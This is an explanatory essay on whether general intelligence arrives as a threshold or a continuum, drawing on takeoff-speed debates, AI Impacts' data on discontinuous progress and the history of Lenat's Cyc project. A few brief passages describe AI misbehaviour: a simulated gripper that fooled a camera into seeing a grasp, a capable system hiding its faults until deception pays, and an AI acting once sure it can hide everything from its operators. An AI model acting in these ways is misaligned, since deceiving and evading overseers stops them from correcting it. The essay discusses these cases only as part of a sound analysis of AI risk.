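# Is general intelligence a threshold or a continuum? Whether an AI must understand most of the world before it is useful

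## What would it mean for general intelligence to be a threshold?

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any intellectual task, arrives all at once or gradually. If it is a threshold, an AI that understands too little of the world is nearly useless, and one that understands somewhat more is suddenly competent. An AI would instead become somewhat more useful with every gain in understanding if general intelligence is a continuum.

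In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected much more abrupt change. People have argued ever since about "fast", "sudden" and "discontinuous" progress, often meaning different things by these words.

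### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Under a test that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. The test requires a middle stage of some years in which AI is strong enough to transform the economy but not yet overwhelming.

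Takeoff can also be measured in other ways. A report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy measures it as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. Its author, Tom Davidson, expects that to take about three years. Gradual progress can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. Economic output can also grow at a different pace from the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which the AI-driven part starts small and outgrows the rest. That part hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate, so a slow advance in the technology shows up as a fast one in the economic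 statistics.

AI Impacts' 2018 article *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that puts some measure well above its past trend. AI Impacts is a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of a human mind. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose the best machine of its kind scored 600 five years ago, scores had been rising by two points a year, and a new machine scores 800. That 200-point gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

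The article uses computer chess as an example and finds a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study of the same kind of ratings, put the jump at four years, in 2008, and attributed part of it to new hardware in the contest. The ratings contain no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes the 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue. They cover programs on standard hardware, so they don't measure Deep Blue, but they show that an event the public saw as a turning point can happen during very regular progress.

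The 2018 article said that jumps of more than about ten years of progress "seem to be rare" across technology, and AI Impacts had then verified only about five. By its last substantial revision in 2020, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 trends. That share is a loose upper bound, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to jump. Ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser and the first nuclear weapons, each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke from the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported about one such jump per thousand years of trend, and concluded that large jumps were more common than expected "though still not that common".

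How often a trend jumps also depends on what is measured. In the AI Impacts data, trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Trends in measures close to a product's purpose averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps equaled a century of progress at the previous rate. Usefulness is a measure of the second kind. That group has only six trends, a weak basis for a rule, but they lower the odds that the usefulness of AI will jump suddenly.

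These counts exclude the first appearance of anything, because any new thing must go from zero to one at some point, as the number of scooters of a given brand does. Someone who believes in a threshold may object that general AI will be a first of this kind. AI Impacts replies that if the novelty matters, some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too.

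### Three curves

A threshold is a level of some input below which a result is nearly absent and above which it is nearly complete. A continuum is the opposing picture, in which more of the input always brings somewhat more of the result. Every real threshold has some width, so the difference is one of degree, and everything depends on which input and which result are in question. Three curves are easily run together:

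- The learning curve plots knowledge share, the fraction of the relevant facts and concepts that a system has, against resources such as computing power, data and researchers' time.
- The usefulness curve plots what the system is worth to its users against its knowledge share.
- The calendar curve plots usefulness against time.

To claim that an AI must understand most of the world before it is any use is to claim a threshold in the usefulness curve. Takeoff and discontinuity, when the measure is usefulness, are properties of the calendar curve. Write u for usefulness, k for knowledge share, R for resources and t for time. Then the speed at which usefulness rises is a product of three slopes:

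du/dt = (du/dk) × (dk/dR) × (dR/dt)

If general intelligence is a threshold, usefulness (u) rises very steeply with knowledge (k) over a short range of k, so du/dk is very large there. Usefulness can still grow at a modest rate over time, since that rate is (du/dk)(dk/dt) and knowledge may be growing slowly in that range.

An imaginary AI office worker becomes useful abruptly at around 85% of the relevant knowledge. At 80% it delivers a hundredth of its full value, and at 90% it delivers nearly all of it. One developer raises the AI's share of that knowledge by one percentage point a year, and another raises it by ten.

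| Knowledge share | Usefulness | Time at 1 point a year | Time at 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | start | start |
| 82% | 6% | 2 years | 2.4 months |
| 85% | 50% | 5 years | 6 months |
| 88% | 94% | 8 years | 9.6 months |
| 90% | 99% | 10 years | 12 months |

The usefulness curve is the same for both developers. The slower developer's customers see the worker's value rise from 1% to 2.5%, 6%, 14% and 29% in successive years. This growth is rapid but has no discontinuity, and it is steady enough at the start for anyone to extrapolate. Customers of the faster developer who check once a year find nothing worth buying one year and a finished worker the next. Which of these happens depends on the learning curve. If the last ten points take ten times the resources and resources double every year, the crossing lasts a little over three years.

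The example has only one task. When there are many tasks with thresholds at different levels, the steps add up to something like a slope. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a similar point about inventions. Most technologies combine many smaller innovations. Each may go quickly from not working to working, but the whole improves smoothly because it works fairly well even with some of them missing. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The arquebus did more damage but fired more slowly and less accurately, and muskets and rifles followed. The essay allows two exceptions. If few people are working on a problem, one team can make several of the breakthroughs in quick succession. Some technologies also cannot work at all until every piece is in place. The essay treats powered flight as an exception on both grounds. The interconnected-knowledge argument,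 which holds that facts can be understood only together, would put general intelligence among the technologies that need every piece.

Spending can also keep a threshold from causing a large jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first gun to reach it would be much better and much more expensive, but not much better value for money. The group presents this as a theoretical argument and cites one supporting case, nuclear weapons. A nuclear chain reaction requires a critical mass of material, which is a very sharp threshold. The first bombs were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

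Some thresholds did produce a jump in calendar time, though, and Grace gives transatlantic flight as an example. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year from 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record at once. A jump like this requires the technology that hasn't yet reached the threshold to keep improving, and to improve faster than the technology that holds the record. Aeroplanes had other uses long before they could cross an ocean, and Alcock and Brown's own plane was a modified bomber. A strong threshold claim about AI holds that partial understanding, by contrast, is of little use for anything, which leaves open who would pay for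 development until the threshold is reached.

### Three claims about thresholds

People who call general intelligence a threshold may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One claim is that a system becomes much more useful once its knowledge passes a threshold. This predicts that a system with half the relevant knowledge will be much less than half as useful as one with all of it. The interconnected-knowledge argument is meant to support this claim.

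Another possible threshold is in how fast a system can learn. Past a certain point, what the system already understands lets it learn the rest easily, perhaps by reading on its own or by improving its own design. This could be true even if its usefulness grew only in proportion to what it knew. Learning quickly is different from knowing a lot, since a bright ten-year-old learns quickly but knows far less than is in an encyclopaedia, which can't learn at all.

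The remaining claim is that generality comes from a core mechanism, a single piece of cognitive machinery that lets a mind handle any domain. On this view, the mechanism is decisive, rather than knowledge or learning speed. A system could accumulate facts indefinitely and stay narrow because it lacked the mechanism, while one that had it might start out knowing almost nothing. When AI became general would then depend on when somebody found the mechanism or training happened to produce it, and a graph of knowledge share would be a poor guide to either.

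### Sudden arrival and explosive aftermath

All three claims leave open what happens once general AI exists. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two hypotheses that people often discuss as one. The first, sudden emergence, is that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until a jump to extremely capable ones. The second, explosive aftermath, is that general AI's abilities increase sharply again after it appears. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI", and notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which one they mean.

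Either could happen without the other. A knowledge threshold or a core mechanism would mainly support sudden emergence. A threshold in learning speed is more relevant to what happens afterward, though it could also shorten the final period before general AI arrives. Christiano's test is about the lead-up, so one can believe that AI will improve extremely fast after it matches people and still expect a slow takeoff, provided that weaker systems have transformed the economy first.

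Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, described the alternatives in a 2020 interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase Garfinkel borrowed from Yudkowsky, the world goes from having only narrow, fairly unimportant systems to having one system with about the abilities of a person, within perhaps a day or a month. In what Garfinkel called smooth expansion, AI takes over more tasks each year while individual systems grow broader, since generality looks "more of a variable than binary". By the time one system could do everything a person can do, it would be far better than people at most of it, and many other powerful systems would already exist. Garfinkel credited Eric Drexler with a third possibility, in which specialised systems continue to do most of the work and very general ones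 never matter much. Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up.

### Warning and practice

Much of the worry about a threshold is that a sudden jump would skip the period in which people could prepare. In the Future of Humanity Institute interview, Garfinkel gave several reasons why gradual progress would be safer. People can extrapolate a trend, whereas a single breakthrough is as hard to foresee as the proof of a theorem. Faults should show up first in systems too weak to do great harm. For instance, a simulated robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object when it wasn't. Engineers can try remedies on crude systems, adjust them as the systems improve, and use intermediate AI tools to check later ones.

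The obvious objection is that a capable system might hide its faults until it could benefit from the deception. Garfinkel replied that clumsier deceptions would probably come to light earlier, given enough weaker systems in use. There would be such systems only if usefulness had no sharp threshold. The reply also depends on gradual progress being slow enough to learn from, since a rise from useless to overpowering could be perfectly smooth and still take only three weeks. Garfinkel conceded, with the example of climate change, that even ample notice guarantees little.

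A threshold need not come as a surprise, however. A ballistic missile has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean at all, and in the 1950s that speed was far above any aeroplane's. Grace points out that someone following the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in the speed of weapons delivery, which cut the time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. If general intelligence has a knowledge threshold, tracking the knowledge share of AI systems might give similar warning. People would still get no practice with weaker systems, because systems below the threshold would not be useful enough to put to work.

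## How does the argument from interconnected knowledge run?

The best-known statement of the interconnected-knowledge argument is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where Christiano, who doubts the argument, answers the main reasons people give for expecting a fast takeoff. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and he thought believers in a fast takeoff must have some reason to expect weaker systems to be far less useful. One possible reason, given under the heading "'Understanding' is discontinuous", is that a system's understanding of the world may tend to "click", going from very little to nearly everything, because "everything is entangled with everything else". On this view, a system that understood only 20% of the world would find almost every sentence on the internet confusing, so it couldn't make sense of any of it.

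Christiano warned that he didn't yet understand this argument and was "unsure if there is anything here". He was a sceptic trying to put other people's intuition into words, and in his few sentences he left out some steps between confusion and a sudden jump in usefulness.

### The argument in steps

With those steps filled in, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts depend on one another. To understand an ordinary sentence or situation, a system needs many facts that nobody has stated.
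2. A system that lacks a large share of these facts misunderstands most of what it meets.
3. A system that misunderstands most of what it meets is of little use.
4. Such a system also learns little, because it can't pick up new facts from material it misunderstands.
5. Therefore, a system stays nearly useless until it has most of the relevant facts, and then it becomes useful all at once.

All four premises are empirical. One could count the unstated facts behind a sample of sentences, test how well people read when they lack some of those facts, check whether anyone pays for half-competent systems, and measure whether learning speeds up as knowledge grows.

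Premise 1 is clearly true to some extent. To understand "The central bank held rates despite pressure from the president", a reader needs to know several things the sentence doesn't state: that the rates are interest rates, that "held" means "left unchanged", that a central bank sets these rates for a whole country, and that presidents often want borrowing to be cheap.

Premise 2 depends on how many such facts a typical sentence needs and on how badly a reader does without one of them. If every sentence needed five separate facts, a system with a random fifth of all facts would have the full set for about one sentence in 3,000. But real learners tend to meet the common facts first, and those are the ones that most sentences need. Partial knowledge is worthless in some cases. If someone tosses a hundred coins and asks whether the number of heads is even, a person who has seen ninety-nine of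 the coins can do no better than a person who has seen none. Premise 2 would hold if most facts about the world worked like this, but few seem to.

The weakest step is premise 3. A system's usefulness depends on what people ask it to do, and they can choose tasks within the part of the world it handles well. A pocket calculator is useful even though it understands nothing about the world. People can also supply what a system lacks. AI Impacts made this point about a related argument, that a machine must reach some minimum level in every skill a job requires before it can replace a person. That minimum would be important if machines had to replace people all at once, but usually they don't. For example, drivers get directions from computers that can't drive. AI Impacts admits that some abilities are hard to share in this way, since a computer's fast reactions don't help a person who is steering.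 Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for work in which people can't supply what the system lacks.

A defender could restrict premise 3 to general usefulness, meaning the ability to do whatever job comes along. A system that misunderstands most things would be bad at that. But then the conclusion is only that general usefulness arrives suddenly. Narrower systems could be very valuable before then, and their sales could pay for the work that leads to the general one.

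The first three premises concern only the usefulness curve. Premise 4 adds that the system learns slowly while it is confused and quickly once it isn't, which would make the change sudden in calendar time too.

Taken strictly, though, premise 4 is too strong, because a system that learned almost nothing while confused could never read its way out of confusion. It has to start with some method that doesn't require understanding. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, relied on people entering facts by hand. Children and language models evidently start in other ways. The further such a method can take a system, the less its confusion holds it back, and the less reason there is to expect its learning speed to change suddenly later.

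### Christiano's two objections

Christiano first objects to premise 1, saying that information is much less entangled than the argument requires. Understanding a bread recipe requires knowing a good deal about kitchens but almost nothing about constitutional law. People also write for readers who have gaps in their knowledge, so they often explain unusual terms or give enough context for readers to guess the meaning. Writers still take a large body of common knowledge for granted, so the objection is only about how entangled information is.

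The second objection is to premise 2. Christiano thinks a general system would understand a little about every domain and improve in each of them, rather than understand some domains fully and others not at all, with the boundary slowly moving outward. Someone who knows nothing about banking can still gather from the sentence about rates that some institution refused to do what a president wanted. That is a poor understanding, but it is better than none, and a reader who knew a little more would get a little more from the sentence.

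Suppose a job draws on ten domains, and the quality of the work depends only on how well the worker understands their weakest one. If an AI system masters one domain each year and knows nothing about those it hasn't yet mastered, it is useless for nine years and perfect in the tenth. If its understanding of all ten domains instead rises by ten percentage points a year, the quality of its work rises at the same rate. So an AI system's usefulness can grow gradually even in a job that requires knowledge of every domain.

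This reply works only if mediocre work has some value. Suppose customers will pay nothing for the job until the system reaches 90% in every domain. The system then earns nothing for the first eight years and starts to sell in the ninth, even though it improved steadily throughout. Improving at the same rate in every domain could make the change more sudden, because many jobs with the same minimum standard would become possible at about the same time. A system that was ahead in some domains and behind in others would reach those standards one after another. The second objection therefore weakens premise 2 but relies on premise 3 being false.

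### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's September 2021 comments on the essay appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a written discussion. He said that the section on understanding had misdescribed the idea, and that he had in mind "a core of overlapping somethingness". Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for building spaceships.

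This is the core-mechanism claim, under which a system could have all the relevant facts about law, history and psychology and still fail at economics because it lacks the core. Under the interconnected-knowledge argument, the system fails because it lacks too many of those facts, and supplying them would fix it. A person who moves to an unfamiliar country has the core but lacks many local facts, and usually copes within weeks despite constant mistakes. The evidence for a core mechanism, chiefly the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, doesn't show that a system must know a large share of what there is to know before it is useful.

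Yudkowsky allowed that AI might be different. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each slightly reduce the network's error. In 2021 he thought this produced mass memorisation of shallow patterns, resulting in a "weird pseudo-intelligence" in domains with enormous amounts of data. He wrote that something between that and human generality might be possible, but nobody had seen it yet. Even if it existed, it wouldn't necessarily be both general enough to double the world economy in four years and unable to build a better AI. He was responding to Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

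Yudkowsky then added an observation that fits the argument he had just disowned. He wrote that one could look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, and marvel at how "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click". If facts are entangled, many abilities should improve together once a model has learned enough facts. But the largest GPT-3 model had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, as the largest GPT-2. Comparing only two models so far apart in size can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement. The comparison would be much more informative with several models in between.

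It also matters whether a click happens during one system's training or between one system and the next. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* includes a reply from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who said that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one. On her view, a jump during training is important only if the finished system is much better than its predecessor. A model might suddenly improve sharply at a subject halfway through training, and its developers might still release a product only modestly better than last year's.

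### Few people defend this exact argument

Few people have defended the interconnected-knowledge argument by name in the form given above. Yudkowsky, the most obvious candidate, says it isn't what he means. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main disagreement is about whether early general AI will come from existing systems that keep improving or from new kinds of system that improve much faster. Neither side has to hold that facts are interconnected.

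AI Impacts encountered a related argument, that general AI is unusually unlikely to come in versions that work but work badly. The group said it didn't understand the basis for this well enough to relay it, but suggested one possibility, that the precursors of general AI might be like half of a word processor, which is useless. This comparison supports a threshold only if partial understanding is like a word processor that has lost a random half of its code, which probably won't start, rather than one with half the usual features, which is still good for writing letters. AI Impacts also pointed out that if an ideal general AI would be much smarter than a person, then people are themselves an example of a lesser version that works.

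The argument may have had more supporters in conversation than in print. On the day Christiano's essay came out, Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the evidence about sudden progress "often seems to live in personal conversations". She had begun collecting the arguments in writing because the debate had changed so few minds.

Some readers of Christiano's essay shared the intuition. One was surprised that Christiano had no feeling for the way things click, said they felt it strongly, and planned to write an essay about it, but gave no argument at the time. Many people have struggled with algebra for weeks and then suddenly seen how it works. But this experience usually concerns one subject and follows a lot of learning that was already useful. It also doesn't show that the student's marks jumped on the same day.

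*Continuity Assumptions* suggests that intuitions of this kind come more from how people do mathematics than from particular observations about the world. If so, evidence may not settle much, because clever people can usually reinterpret a new result to fit their existing view. For example, people can see GPT-3 as either a sudden jump in ability or another step in gradual progress.

In 2019 a reader gave a fuller defence, setting out some intuitions in favour of a sudden change. The reader imagined copying a twelve-year-old's mind many times, giving the copies a thousand years of subjective time to study the entire internet, and asking them for valuable new research. The reader thought they would probably fail. Copies of the same person at nineteen might fail too, but they had some chance of succeeding spectacularly. Somewhere between those ages, the copies might become able to tell good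 ideas from bad ones, divide up the work sensibly and rethink their plans when they learned something new. They could then find whatever else they needed.

This is the best case for something like premise 4, and the reader presented it as speculation. The twelve-year-olds can read most sentences on the internet well enough, but they lack judgment. They are still useful, since they can run errands, look after a pet and explain a video game. The thought experiment therefore supports a threshold in how well a system learns.

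### The missing gear

A wiki page, *Missing gear for intelligence*, groups the interconnected-knowledge argument with several others. In all of them, the last piece of a general AI could be small and still make an enormous difference, as a missing gear can stop a whole machine. The "understanding is discontinuous" argument is the most specific, because it assumes that the last piece has to do with understanding. The most general version assumes only a threshold beyond which results change sharply. For instance, an AI with an IQ of 30 might be no help in AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate some of it. The first project to reach 35 would then pull away from its competitors.

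The interconnected-knowledge argument is about a system that lacks a great many facts, where each missing fact adds to its confusion. A missing gear could stop a system that had 99% of the facts, whether or not those facts were interconnected. Proof that comprehension improves steadily with knowledge would therefore weaken the interconnected-knowledge argument but hardly affect the missing-gear argument.

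The page also distinguishes the missing gear from a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough that general intelligence would require. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that progress could be continuous even if such a breakthrough is needed. Researchers might make it early, when computers were still too slow to run the result cheaply, and performance would then improve along with the hardware. The same could happen with a missing gear.

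Yudkowsky has defended something close to this idea. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights needn't have 95% of the later system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was the first version good enough to start replacing other methods of finding them. These examples show that technical similarity is a poor guide to impact. They are weaker evidence that the missing piece can be small, since Yudkowsky credits AlphaFold 2's success to many ingredients that only DeepMind knew how to combine.

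He gave another example in which partial ability might have no visible effect. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason not to act, because they would catch it, but one that was certain it could hide everything might act. The threshold here comes from the AI's situation, and the underlying skill could still improve smoothly.

*Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, on the mathematician John von Neumann. Dai argues that von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, so a comparable gain in AI might need only a few adjustments to a design. That may be right, but a typical professor is already very useful, so a small change can produce a large gain in ability without the earlier design being useless.

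The page also quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that limits the comparison with a machine. Evolution can't have produced a literal missing gear, he observed, because that phrase describes removing a part from a machine built around it. Our ancestors' brains had to work without whatever came later. Engineers, similarly, rarely build a machine around a part they don't have. A modern petrol engine won't run without spark plugs, but nineteenth-century engineers who had no reliable ones sold engines that lit the fuel with a flame or a hot tube.

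## Did the attempt to build a knowledge threshold by hand succeed?

Cyc was an attempt to get a machine past a threshold of knowledge. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and worked on it until his death in 2023. He planned for people to type in common-sense facts until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to about 30 million facts and rules and found paying customers, but it never learned mainly by reading.

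### The theory behind Cyc

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum explained why the plan should work. Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. From these systems, he and Lenat drew what they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a program does a hard task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, and much less because of general methods of reasoning.

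Their main example was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space left about 42.9 million possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million, rules of thumb about mass spectrometry to 1.3 million, and basic chemistry to 1.1 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left only one. A chemist can do little with a million candidates, so in this case nearly all the usefulness came from the last set of rules. The order of the steps exaggerates the effect, though, because the most powerful rules happened to come last.

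Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many hard tasks had a "competence threshold". Each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last until the program is about as good as a typical practitioner, and after that more knowledge mostly covers rare cases. But they put this threshold at only 50 to 1,000 rules for many useful jobs, and they counted over a thousand expert systems that were already profitable. So they didn't think a program must understand most of the world before it is useful.

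They thought a program did need knowledge of most of the world to cope with the unexpected. Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. A person in unfamiliar territory falls back on more general knowledge or draws an analogy with a distant subject. An engineer with a strange circuit, for example, might simply hit it or think of leaks in water pipes. The breadth hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour often depends on these two abilities. A program would therefore need "consensus reality", the huge number of things that everyone knows and hardly anyone writes down. It would also need this knowledge to read, even to tell who was flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York".

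Lenat's earlier work also gave him reason to believe that ignorance slows learning. In the 1970s he had written AM, a program that started with about a hundred mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing interesting ideas. Its successor, Eurisko, could revise its own rules of thumb, and with a good deal of help from Lenat it designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. It too stopped producing interesting ideas. Lenat concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge. This is premise 4 of the interconnected-knowledge argument, three decades before Christiano wrote his version.

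### The predicted crossover

People type in facts at a fairly constant rate, however much the program already holds. The program should read faster as it learns more. At some point it would gain facts faster by reading than from people typing them in, and people could stop entering them by hand. Once the program had read everything humanity knew, it would have to do its own research.

How sudden this would be depends on how steeply reading speed rises with knowledge. Suppose the staff add ten percentage points of knowledge share a year, and reading matches that rate at 30%. The pace of learning doesn't jump at that point, because the two rates are equal there by definition. Adding the remaining 70 points by hand would take seven years. Reading would take about 3.6 years if its speed is proportional to knowledge, and about 1.4 if its speed rises with the cube of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's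 estimate was more cautious. They allowed about a decade for entering knowledge by hand and another for reading, and thought a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge might be possible by the end of the century.

They estimated that consensus reality held about a million concepts. To get this figure, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, and in a separate calculation assumed that a child forms four lasting memories an hour until adulthood. They thought a program would need roughly 20–50% of the total. They reasoned that a speaker who mentions a concept expects the listener to know it, and that a listener who fails to recognize several concepts in a row is missing too much. If useful concepts are spread evenly, a program with 30% of them has a 30% chance of knowing the one it needs.

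That calculation describes a continuum. A program with 10% of the concepts would fail three times in a row in 73% of cases, one with 30% in 34%, and one with 50% in about 13%. Failures become steadily rarer as the program gains concepts, and the only threshold is the point at which the speaker loses patience. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that the even spread was a guess, and said the way to find out was to build the program.

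### Forty years of entering facts

Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed readers already knew. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. By then the staff had spent a person-century on the work and entered about a million such statements, using some 100,000 concepts. Lenat had intended the million to be a "critical mass" that would let Cyc start learning from text in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he wrote that the project was moving toward that transition, and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

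Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed kept rising. In *CYC-O*, a 1990s Wired interview, the interviewer noted that his estimate had gone from one million rules to two million and then four million. Lenat replied that his team had badly underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million things had to be added over the next decade. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would help Cyc reach 100 million statements by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows.

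In 2016 he said the general part of the work was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described plans to sell the system through a company called Lucid. Lucid was working with banks and with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors would use the system to find patients for clinical studies.

The fullest outside history is Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, from 2025, which collects the figures that Lenat and his company, Cycorp, released over the years.

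| | Forecast in 1987 | Result by the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million concepts | About 30 million statements |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Entry by hand | About 10 years | Still going after nearly 40 |

The two sizes aren't directly comparable, because describing one concept takes many statements. Lenat thought the exact counts meant little. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and a single rule saying that two occupations are usually independent replaced a million separate statements like "Surgeons are rarely masons". This makes it hard to measure a system's knowledge share, because the share depends on how the facts are written down.

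The cost of adding a statement is a better guide to whether the crossover came. If Cyc had learned to read for itself, each new statement should have become almost free. Liu estimates that the cost fell from about $5 per statement between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. But many industries have cut costs by as much through practice, and the later statements may have been easier to enter because many were business rules that a customer had already written out.

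The plan stalled at getting Cyc to read. By about 2000, Cyc could turn its logical statements into stiff but correct English. Translating English into logic was much harder, and in 2006 Cycorp reported that one of its systems for doing so produced correct statements only about half the time. In his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, Lenat said that people still checked every new statement by hand. He and Marcus also judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were often better than Cyc at understanding ordinary language. By then, Lenat hoped for a hybrid of Cyc and large language models, according to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*.

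Cyc did have practical uses, and Cycorp stayed in business for decades. Besides answering the clinic's questions, Cyc ran a database on terrorism for the American government from 2004 to 2008. In both systems, users chose from interpretations that Cyc offered, so it didn't have to understand free text on its own. Lenat said that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system before that project began. If so, general knowledge was at least reusable, as the breadth hypothesis predicts. But some former employees suspected that much of the success came from specialists building narrow solutions by hand inside Cyc, which ordinary software could have matched more cheaply.

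### Smith's objection

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had doubted the whole approach in 1991, in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, a reply that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed alongside an expanded version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. Smith complained that they went straight from the broad intuition that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge to the details of engineering, with almost no theory of what knowledge is or how a symbol comes to mean anything. In his view, what a statement means depends on the situation and on what someone is doing with it. A person who knows that water flows downhill can also tilt a jug, step around a puddle and see which way is down, whereas a sentence in the database is connected to such abilities only by the people who read it.

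If Smith was right, the number of statements is the wrong measure, and a system with a hundred million of them might be no closer to understanding than it was with one million. Lenat and Feigenbaum's partial answer was to plan to describe perception and movement in enough detail for the program to reason about people who see and move. They also preferred to run the experiment before settling the philosophical question. The results have supported Smith's view of explicit statements. But the claim that understanding requires direct involvement in the physical world is harder to defend now that language models trained largely on text handle ordinary language so well.

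### Content or architecture?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Lenat's work in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, which he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but said Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. He argued that Eurisko had failed to keep improving because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a vast number of possibilities, and that a better design was needed.

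Hanson answered in a post called *I Heart Cyc*, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He pointed out that Lenat had drawn a different lesson from Eurisko, which was that architecture is overrated and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take its author's explanation seriously. Yudkowsky had responded only with a list of his earlier essays. One of their themes was that a word in a program is like a lever detached from its machine, because it lacks the mental machinery that gives it meaning in a human head. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with this.

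Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close to its size and integration. He also expected AI that could use Cyc to arrive well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. One commenter rightly doubted this, as language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc's help. Their success counts against Hanson's choice of source more than his general view, because they also owe a great deal to the quantity of material they learned from.

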